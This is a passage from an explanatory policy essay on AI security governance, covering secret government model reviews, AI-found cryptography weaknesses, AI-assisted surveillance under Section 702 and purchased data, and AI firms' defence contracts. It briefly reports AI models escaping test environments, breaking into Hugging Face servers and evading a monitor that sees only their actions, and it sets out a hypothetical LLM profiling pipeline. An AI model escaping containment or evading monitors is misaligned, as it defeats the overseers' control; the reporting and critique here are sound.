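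Officials have been more open about some related work. In August the government's cybersecurity agency published a fact sheet on GOLD EAGLE, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads as a large reduction in the programme. The programme would now sort reports of software flaws and remove duplicates before passing them to an existing system. The fact sheet leaves open who takes part and on what terms, and the index of withheld records lists no document about the terms.

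In October 2026 Trump gave the intelligence agencies an even larger part in AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The task force's first big step was fairly public, though critics might expect an intelligence chief to run it in secret. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House released the companies' names and the dates. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Whether officials publish those standards will be better evidence of the task force's openness than Clayton's job title.

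### The case for secrecy

There is a serious argument for withholding information about both tests of powerful AI and discoveries. According to The Next Web, the best defence of keeping the framework unpublished is that foreign adversaries could learn from it what the government checks and what it misses, though the administration hadn't made this argument publicly. Two months later, AI companies gave a much clearer example of information that could do harm.

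On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that they had told the US government first, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

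The companies didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods. This is easy to defend. People who find a security flaw usually tell whoever can repair it and publish the details later, which works well when an update can reach most users within weeks. But an encryption algorithm may be built into a huge number of devices and programs, and replacing it everywhere can take years. If the companies published a method for breaking it today, attackers could use the method long before many of the people at risk had replaced the algorithm.

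Outsiders had to take only part of this on trust. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It too saw no immediate threat. Secrecy about the details still did some harm, because people began to guess. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply in price, as Bloomingbit reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The Financial Times offered some reassurance by reporting that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

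According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

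In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would mostly delay the people trying to repair the damage, while a rival with a similar model could continue.

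Goldwasser's argument also implies that the companies should keep their methods secret only for a limited time. A secret that others are likely to discover protects people only for a while, and the delay helps only if they use it to replace the weak algorithms. The NSA seems to have understood this, since on 2 December it urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Its request also calls for caution because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other people don't know about. There is no evidence that this was its motive, but the potential conflict of interest is a good reason not to leave the decision about disclosure to the agency alone.

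### A dangerous method and a rule for companies

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the part of their discovery that an attacker could use, but they told the public that the weaknesses exist, who found them and which standards are unaffected. Banks and hospitals can therefore begin to protect themselves without learning how the attack works. The White House has been far less open about its framework, although an attacker could not use most of what a framework like this contains, such as a definition of "covered frontier model", a description of how officials choose trusted partners, or the name of the law that authorizes them to do so.

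The Next Web makes an argument for secrecy, then answers that the government could publish the parameters of a review without publishing the contents of the tests. Driving tests work in much the same way. Learners don't know the exact route, but they know which skills the examiner will assess and how many faults they can make, and few people would say that publishing those criteria makes the roads more dangerous.

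Developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold, and a defender of the framework might cite this as a reason for secrecy. Such cheating is a real problem with tests in general, but the present kind of secrecy does little to solve it, because the developers, who have the most to gain from cheating, have already seen the framework. It is the public, who have no models for the NSA to test, that cannot see it. The executive order even allows officials to share classified assessments with the developers.

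Some passages would be harder to publish. If the framework explains how the government guards a model during the 30 days, releasing that part could help someone steal the model. The threshold for hacking skill may also be sensitive, though Protect Democracy didn't ask for it. Officials could black out those lines. Freedom of information law requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and it is hard to believe that seven pages about a voluntary procedure contain nothing the public could safely read.

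It is harder to decide whether the government should publish the names of the trusted partners. A company with early access to a powerful hacking model is a tempting target, and publishing its name might help a foreign intelligence service find it. But early access is valuable, and a secret list would make it easy to reward the president's friends. The government could reduce both risks by publishing its selection criteria immediately and the names only after the model's general release, when early access no longer makes a company a special target.

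AI companies have already done something similar with sensitive information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, independent research groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Protect Democracy cited both reports in its lawsuit and argued that researchers trying to prevent another escape can't know whether the government's reviews even test for one.

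### What Britain's institute publishes

The British institute was already withholding some information, partly for national security reasons, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In its 2024 account of how it evaluates models, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish selected results without commercially or nationally sensitive information. When it released its first technical results that May, it identified the five models only by colour.

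The institute became more open later in 2024, when it and its American counterpart published reports on named models they had tested before release, including OpenAI's o1. It still publishes a lot of research under its new name, some of it alarming. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute has also disclosed a failure of its own. LawAI (2026), a research institute on law and AI, lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having announced a serious AI agent containment failure in the summer of 2026. A government department that used "security" mainly to protect itself from embarrassment would probably not have announced such a failure.

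Outsiders in Britain still see only the results the institute chooses to publish, and they can't repeat a test whose details are confidential. That matters less than it would in the United States because the institute can't stop a model's release, so developers don't need to know the pass mark. If Parliament let the institute block models, a company whose model it had rejected would have good reason to ask how the test worked, and the 2024 confidentiality policy would be much harder to defend.

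## Has it widened government surveillance?

The security turn has given governments few new legal powers to watch people. But AI has made their existing powers much stronger, and the Trump administration has scrapped the main US rules on how intelligence agencies could use AI.

The biggest recent additions to surveillance law came in April 2024, before the turn. That month Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*, Congress made 56 changes to it. Many tightened the rules, but at least two loosened them. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that agencies could now search the messages to vet foreigners who want to visit the United States, without suspecting them of anything, and could collect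 messages about the drug trade. Britain's Parliament also gave its intelligence agencies a lighter procedure that April for keeping large datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy.

The charge that surveillance has widened therefore depends mostly on what AI adds to older powers. Faiza Patel, also of the Brennan Center, wrote two articles about this in July 2026, one on data that agencies buy and the other on messages they collect under Section 702.

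### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018 that investigators need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of somebody's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the rule to much shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

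Agencies can avoid the warrant requirement by buying personal information from data brokers, which collect much of it from phone apps and sell it to anyone who wants it. As Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the government argues that *Carpenter* covers only records it forces a company to produce, so it needs no warrant to buy them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, military and intelligence agencies buy the data under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that sets the basic rules for American intelligence.

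*Surveillance for Sale*, by Resch, recounts that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compared government purchases of location data to police without a warrant paying your landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key. The comparison is slightly unfair to the government, because advertisers and investment funds can legally buy location data, whereas a landlord doesn't sell keys to every passer-by. Still, the government can put people on a watchlist or question them at the border, and an investment fund can't. That is a reason to forbid only the government from buying the data, even if such a rule may seem odd.

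The Pentagon was buying personal data long before the security turn. In 2020 the magazine Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency was receiving location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon admits that it buys such data but has not said how much.

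### From a weather app to a profile

An agency could use methods that Patel describes to turn one person's purchased records into a written profile, as in the following example of an invented person.

1. A nurse installs a free weather app, which records her phone's location every few minutes. The records carry an advertising ID, a code that identifies the phone but not its owner. The app's maker sells them to a broker.
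2. An intelligence agency buys a year of records for everyone in her city who uses such apps.
3. Software finds where her phone spends its nights and its working days. One place is a small house and the other is a hospital. Property records supply her name.
4. The software maps her routine, which analysts call a "pattern of life". It includes Friday prayers at a mosque, a monthly visit to a clinic and one afternoon at a rally against immigration raids.
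5. A language model searches a local web forum, where somebody using a false name complains about night shifts on a children's ward and about the raids. The posts contain no phone number or email address, but the model connects them to the nurse by their content and style.
6. The model writes a paragraph describing her as a Muslim nurse who is hostile to immigration enforcement and likely to help organise the next protest.

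Intelligence agencies could do the first four steps before language models existed, with tools such as Palantir's Gotham software. Those tools mostly link datasets through a shared detail, such as a name or phone number. Language models can also work with uncategorized reports, transcripts and posts. In studies that Patel cites, the models matched accounts under false names to public LinkedIn profiles, and identified some of the people in a set of interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

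The profile could easily be wrong. The nurse may have gone to the rally to fetch her teenage son, and a colleague may have written the posts. Researchers tested five language models and found that the models overestimated the chance of their own answers being right by between 20 and 60 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an analyst still can't easily tell which parts of a fluent paragraph come from records and which are guesses. The analyst also has a reason to accept the profile, since ignoring a correct warning may bring more blame than acting on a false one. The nurse might then face extra questions at the border without ever learning why.

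Patel points out that an analyst without a particular person in mind could ask a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, or to organise an anti-abortion rally. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The cost of the agents limited how many people the Army could watch. With a model, an agency can read far more with far fewer staff, so it no longer needs much of a reason to look at any one person.

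There is no public proof that an agency has carried out all six steps, but the idea is more than speculation. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the Washington privacy group EPIC, discusses a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to use AI on bulk commercial data about Americans. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, which was one cause of its dispute with the Pentagon.

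### How language models change Section 702 searches

Section 702 lets agencies collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. If one of those targets writes to a cousin in Ohio, the agencies get the cousin's side of the conversation too. They can later search the database for the cousin's name without a warrant.

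To run a search, an analyst must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that aren't too broad, and record facts that justify the search. These rules suit a search engine that looks for exact terms, such as an email address.

A search engine with a language model works differently, as *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains. The model first turns every stored message into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst types a question, the model converts it too and finds the messages whose numbers are closest. A search for people who fear arrest could then find a message that says only "they came to my brother's house last night". The article argues that the NSA and the CIA probably use something similar, although the details are blacked out in the public versions of the court rulings.

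The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and supervises Section 702, has already accepted some automation. In 2023 it approved NSA rules that separate "processing" from searching. Processing includes machine actions that "identify, curate, label, or organize" messages, as long as the machine neither shows them to a person nor uses them itself. A year later the court approved a CIA system that mines messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst makes a proper search. The judges reasoned that sorting messages harms nobody until someone retrieves them.

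The *Texas Law Review* article supports the court on this. Under its test, an automated step deserves closer legal scrutiny only if that step alone can reveal private information to someone. Patel (2026) is more worried, and argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models erode the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties.

The cousin in Ohio shows why the court's approach may not be enough. By the time an analyst has to justify a search, a machine may have sorted all of the cousin's messages by subject, so a single permitted search can reveal much more than it used to. The agencies also protect Americans by replacing their names with general terms in many reports, but this works less well if a model can recognise people from the remaining details. The database is still much narrower than a broker's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's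 *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702* notes that a search for an American returns something only if that person was in contact with a foreign target or a target was talking about them, so the nurse in the earlier example might not appear in the database.

### Where Section 702 stands

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the law allows existing court approvals to run until they expire, and lawmakers say the surveillance court gave a one-year approval in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

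AI played little part in the lapse of Section 702. Republican leaders refused to allow votes on reforms, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. Democratic support collapsed after Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal official who had worked on mortgages, to run the intelligence services temporarily.

By November 2026 some senior Democrats wanted to restore FISA Section 702 before the new Congress met. They included Jim Himes and Mark Warner, their party's leading members on the two intelligence committees (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. One Republican senator hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, that was still undecided, according to *The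 restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

A warrant requirement would make it harder to search for Americans' messages, but it wouldn't necessarily affect automated sorting, which the court does not count as a search. The proposed requirement also wouldn't help people outside the United States, because it doesn't cover them.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told intelligence and defence agencies to adopt AI, but an accompanying framework banned some uses, required more scrutiny for "high-impact" ones and set minimum practices for managing risk. The framework prohibited using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech.

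Civil-liberties groups thought the limits were too weak. The ACLU objected at the time that national security agencies shouldn't police themselves. Patel called the memorandum and framework an important step forward, but wrote that they gave agencies too much discretion over safeguards and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. According to The Spokesman-Review, government lawyers described their guidance on intelligence agencies' use of AI as preliminary and said officials should revisit it in six months, by which time Trump would be president.

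Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that the old document had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also cancelled the "associated guidance". It forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this adds very little because the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. In the government's view, buying the nurse's records is neither unauthorised nor unlawful.

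EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum had no framework comparable to Biden's. It was also troubled by a promise to respect the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution also protects many noncitizens in the United States. The White House did order a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, due in early September, but it also ordered a classified annex. The annex's rules might be strict, but the people they protect couldn't check whether agencies were following them.

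The Constitution, Executive Order 12333 and each agency's rules for carrying out that order still apply. A separate framework from 2024 covers data that intelligence agencies buy. It calls for more protection of "sensitive" datasets but doesn't automatically count location data as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset it buys contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or enough to reveal a pattern of life, and then chooses which safeguards to apply.

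Not everyone thinks the older rules are too loose. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that intelligence rules written for searchable databases make little sense for AI models, which learn from records without storing them individually. Feldman says they discourage agencies from building their own models and push them towards commercial systems that are harder to inspect. Feldman proposes legal protection for models with privacy safeguards that others can verify. That would improve how agencies train models, but it wouldn't stop an agency from using a well-designed model to analyze data it had bought.

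### Exemptions in Britain and Europe, and a poor inventory

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, investigates what intelligence agencies do with AI, mainly in Britain. Its researchers couldn't inspect any systems, so they worked from leaked documents, vague procurement notices, policy papers and the public statements of intelligence chiefs. They concluded that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. The tools can probably analyse people's opinions, map their relationships, track and predict their movements, and pick out targets.

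The words "appear" and "probably" are important because procurement notices and speeches don't show how often officials use a tool or how well it works. A notice shows what an agency wanted to buy, and a speech shows what its chief wanted people to believe. The researchers also suggest that AI may change surveillance as much as the spread of unencrypted internet use did in the 1990s. That is a reasonable guess, but their method could not establish it.

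Their conclusion about the rules relies less on guesswork. They found that when the British government regulates AI, it continues to exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules, which leaves those agencies with "few guardrails or consequences". That is a little too sweeping, because British agencies need warrants for their most intrusive powers, judges must approve many of these warrants, and a commissioner inspects the agencies' work. But this system mainly governs how the agencies get and examine data, and does less to regulate how accurate a model must be before somebody acts on what it writes.

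The European Union made a similar exception. Its AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. This exemption is consistent with the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act does apply if an intelligence agency lends its face recognition system to the police for ordinary crime, although outsiders would have to learn of the loan before they could challenge it.

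The exemption also predates the security turn. EU lawmakers wrote it while the British institute still had "safety" in its name. The rest of the law regulates AI much more strictly than Britain or the United States does.

American civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of the AI systems they use, so surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) should be easier to follow than surveillance by the NSA. DHS includes ICE, which has used Palantir's FALCON-SA tool to link government and commercial records. But in October 2026, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford) found that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. Legal exemptions can't excuse this failure, because the standards did apply. The finding also suggests that narrowing the exemptions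 would achieve little unless someone made agencies complete their inventories properly.

### The governments' replies

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that AI contracts needed no extra ban on mass surveillance of Americans because existing law and Pentagon policy already prohibit it. Patel answers that this depends on what counts as surveillance, and that the Pentagon does not count buying data. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location records.

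The government's legal case for Section 702 is stronger for collecting messages than for searching them. Four appeals courts have held that it is reasonable for agencies to collect Americans' messages while targeting foreigners. Courts disagree about later searches of those messages for an American's name. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that such searches require a warrant or a recognised exception, while the surveillance court has rejected that argument.

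Officials also point to better oversight. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that since 2024 the Justice Department has had to review every FBI search for an American within 180 days, and that the surveillance court must appoint outside advisers when it considers new approvals. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a large improvement even though the number rose from 5,518 in 2024. The drop is less reassuring about the use of AI, because the figures count searches and not automated sorting. So far, though, the court's known approvals of automation concern the NSA and the CIA, not the FBI.

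Finally, the government argues that the surveillance works. It says that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, and that searches for Americans have helped prevent cyberattacks and identify people whom foreign powers were targeting. In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk. Officials defend buying data in much the same way. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, say this practice can produce valuable intelligence.

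Section 702 is clearly useful, but the 60 per cent figure mostly supports collecting foreigners' messages, which a warrant requirement would not restrict. The cyberattacks are a better argument against the requirement, because investigators may need to search the collected messages quickly for information about a hacked American company. The warrant rule proposed in 2024 had exceptions for known cyber threats, imminent danger to life and searches to which the person consents, but the Biden administration still opposed it.

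### How much did the security turn cause?

Surveillance law allowed most of this before 2025. Section 702 dates from 2008, the military was buying location data by 2020, and the surveillance court approved automated processing in 2023. If both AI institutes had kept their old names and remits, an agency could still have bought the nurse's records and asked a model to write about her. The institutes don't monitor the public. Even the British institute's criminal misuse team, which studies what criminals might do with AI, has no power to intercept messages.

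The security turn matters more for the limits that Trump removed. Officials had cut fairness at NIST mainly for reasons unrelated to security, but in the new memorandum they justified dropping Biden's rules on security grounds, complaining that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the adoption of AI while America's competitors pressed ahead. They also gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly get the most advanced models. As a result, intelligence agencies will have better tools sooner, with fewer published rules about using them.

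But Biden's memorandum was also part of the security turn, and it contained limits. A government can treat AI as a security matter and still ban the profiling of protesters. The critics therefore have a stronger case against the Trump administration's version of the turn than against the whole idea of AI security.

Patel also worries about how the administration wants to use its powers. In 2025 Trump issued a separate memorandum on domestic terrorism that she considers broad enough to cover civil society groups with anti-capitalist or anti-Christian views. Officials have designated some foreign groups as terrorists, which could give intelligence agencies a reason to investigate Americans connected with them. Neither measure was about AI, but both would make a model that can infer people's politics more dangerous.

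### The remedies that EFF and others want

Most of the proposed remedies concern surveillance law, which makes sense if that is where most of the power comes from. On 12 November 2026, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress not to slip Section 702 into the defence bill. They wanted Congress to require agencies to get a warrant or other court order before reading Americans' private messages, and to stop the government from buying data to get around the warrant rules. Rocco reports in *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* that a coalition of 14 groups had made similar requests. In 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many purchases of sensitive data, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

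Closing the loophole would have stopped the nurse's profile at the second step, before any model processed her records. That makes it a better remedy than a rule about models, because agencies replace their models often and outsiders can rarely inspect them. But it wouldn't cover data the government already holds. For that data, *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) proposes that Congress widen the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals, and add independent oversight.

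EFF made a broader demand in June 2026, the day before Trump replaced Biden's memorandum. Its policy analyst Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong, clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). By that standard, the White House was wrong to tell agencies to speed up before it had set the detailed rules.

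In November EFF turned to cybersecurity, the subject governments most often use to justify the security turn. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) discusses that year's break-ins by AI systems under test, including those at Hugging Face and an Australian government health website. It blames the developers for neglecting well-known precautions and monitoring their tests so poorly that they discovered most of the break-ins long afterwards. If that is right, companies could prevent many such incidents by isolating their test systems and monitoring them properly, without the government collecting any more data about the public.

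## Why do critics object to AI companies' defence work?

Critics object to AI companies' defence work mainly because they think armed forces are adopting models that nobody has shown to be reliable enough for war. Some also fear that companies will use their military ties to escape regulation. The worry about reliability has better support. The companies have good reasons to help democracies defend themselves, but those reasons don't determine what error rate is acceptable in a model that helps choose targets.

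### How the companies opened their models to the military

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company rewrote the policy on 10 January. The new version dropped the words "military and warfare" but still told customers not to develop weapons or hurt people, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). A spokesperson said that OpenAI wanted rules that were easy to remember, and later added that it hoped to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still gives only clarity and more specific guidance as reasons for the rewrite.

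Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had moved from a plain ban on military use towards a requirement to obey the law, and that much warfare is lawful. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided the weapons themselves. She called that distinction "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. But the old ban may have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI had declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

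Other companies soon moved in the same direction:

- November 2024: Meta opened Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, to American defence and intelligence users. It worked through contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. One partner, Scale AI, built a version called Defense Llama to help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.
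- November 2024: Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's software, for tasks such as processing large amounts of complex data.
- February 2025: Google dropped a pledge from 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.
- July 2025: the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

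Most of this happened before Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's change came more than a year before that, so the official switch from "safety" to "security" can't have started it.

The Pentagon could pay each of the four companies up to $200 million, but had not committed to spending that much. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The office's head, Doug Matty, said the Pentagon would use commercial AI for warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Jim Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, described his company's contract as part of a "long-standing collaboration" with the Pentagon.

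The contracts stayed out of public view until The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that they show an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records also show the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are one of the ways a company enforces its own limits, so the Pentagon was asking OpenAI to weaken a safeguard. The request also has an innocent explanation, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is useless to an officer who has to store ammunition.

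### Which agreements are in force

The July 2025 awards were two-year contracts that run until mid-2027 unless the parties end or extend them (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). Google, OpenAI and xAI also supply the Pentagon's general AI portal, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI has a separate agreement for classified systems, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026.

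In September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By contrast, a contractor that has downloaded Meta's Llama can run it on its own computers whatever Meta later decides.

OpenAI's current policy, in effect since 20 November 2026, forbids customers to use the company's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", or for national security work without approval. But OpenAI can exempt approved partners from "certain restrictions", and it doesn't say whether these include the ban on weapons. In its separate principles for this work, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability",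 including decisions to use force.

This is more candid than the 2024 policy, since OpenAI now admits that it works with the military and states its conditions. The conditions do not specify how much human checking is "appropriate" or how good the model has to be before anyone relies on it.

### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Khlaaf later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, she and Sarah Myers West argue that engineers worked out a method for answering such questions during the Cold War, and that AI companies are abandoning that method.

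The critics begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr thought that experts could estimate how likely a machine was to kill someone, but that a democracy shouldn't let them decide how much of that risk people had to accept. Risk thresholds are supposed to reflect a society's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it will accept.

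Starr also noticed that people don't simply add up harms. For example, disabling one person for a year may seem worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total is the same. He believed that autocracies and armed forces tend to count the total loss to society, while democracies also consider what happens to each individual.

Engineers can then express the threshold in numbers. One common scale has four "safety integrity levels" for devices that must work in an emergency, such as a valve that shuts off gas. A device at the lowest level may fail in 1 to 10 of every 100 emergencies, and one at the highest level in no more than 1 of every 10,000.

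The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals to limit the risk to people who live near nuclear plants. Their risk of dying soon after a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant shouldn't exceed 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from everything else. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use these goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998).

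Suppose a town of 100,000 people is near a plant. If other accidents kill about 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the town can expect 50 accidental deaths a year, and the plant may add 0.05, or one death every twenty years. If cancer from other causes kills about 2 in every 1,000 people a year, the town can expect 200 cancer deaths a year, and the plant may add one every five years. These are long-run averages, and there might be no deaths for decades and then many at once.

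Khlaaf and Myers West simplify this history a little. The commission adopted its goals in 1986, nearly thirty years after the first American commercial plant opened, and in a policy statement rather than a regulation. But it did publish numbers that plant operators and their opponents could argue about. As Khlaaf and Myers West point out, governments have not agreed on any such number for AI.

### A limit for a model that proposes targets

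The nuclear rule shows what a limit for military AI might look like, though Khlaaf and Myers West don't calculate one. In a hypothetical case, an army fighting in a region with a million civilians uses a model to analyse drone footage and intercepted messages and propose 1,000 targets a year. The army strikes the targets that officers review and approve. Each mistaken strike, on a place with no military use, kills two civilians on average.

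1. In peacetime, other accidents would kill about 500 of the million civilians a year.
2. The limit is 0.1 per cent of that, so the model's mistakes may kill one civilian every two years.
3. At two deaths per mistaken strike, the army may make one such strike every four years. The model will have proposed 4,000 targets by then, so only one wrong proposal in 4,000 may lead to a strike.
4. If the officers catch nine out of ten wrong proposals, the model itself may be wrong once in 400.

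A model that was right 99 per cent of the time would fail this test. It would propose ten wrong targets a year, the officers would fail to catch one of them, and two civilians would die, which is four times the limit.

Testers would also have to show that the model met the limit. To be 95 per cent confident of an error rate below one in 400, they would need about 1,200 cases in a row without a mistake, or about 12,000 if they couldn't count on the officers to catch nine errors out of ten. The cases would have to resemble the real war, and the testers would have to know the right answer to each. They would need to test the officers too, because an officer who catches that many errors in an exercise may catch fewer on the fortieth proposal of the night. They would have to repeat much of this work when the company updated the model.

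Some of the choices behind these numbers are political. If the army used the region's wartime death rate as its baseline, a bloodier war would allow more mistakes. Civilians in a foreign war zone also have no say in the limit and may gain nothing from the weapon, unlike the neighbours of an American nuclear plant, who can vote and many of whom use its electricity. The limit would cover only mistakes, so it would exclude civilian deaths that a commander expects from an attack on a real military target. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, permits such an attack if the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

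An army might reply that its human planners have never had to meet such a standard. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the yardstick because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their argument is only partly convincing. A model that beats a human analyst may still not be safe enough, but if the army is going to strike anyway, it matters whether the model or the analyst makes fewer fatal mistakes. A sensible rule could require the model to meet a fixed safety standard and also do better than the people it replaces.

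### What AI companies mean by "safety"

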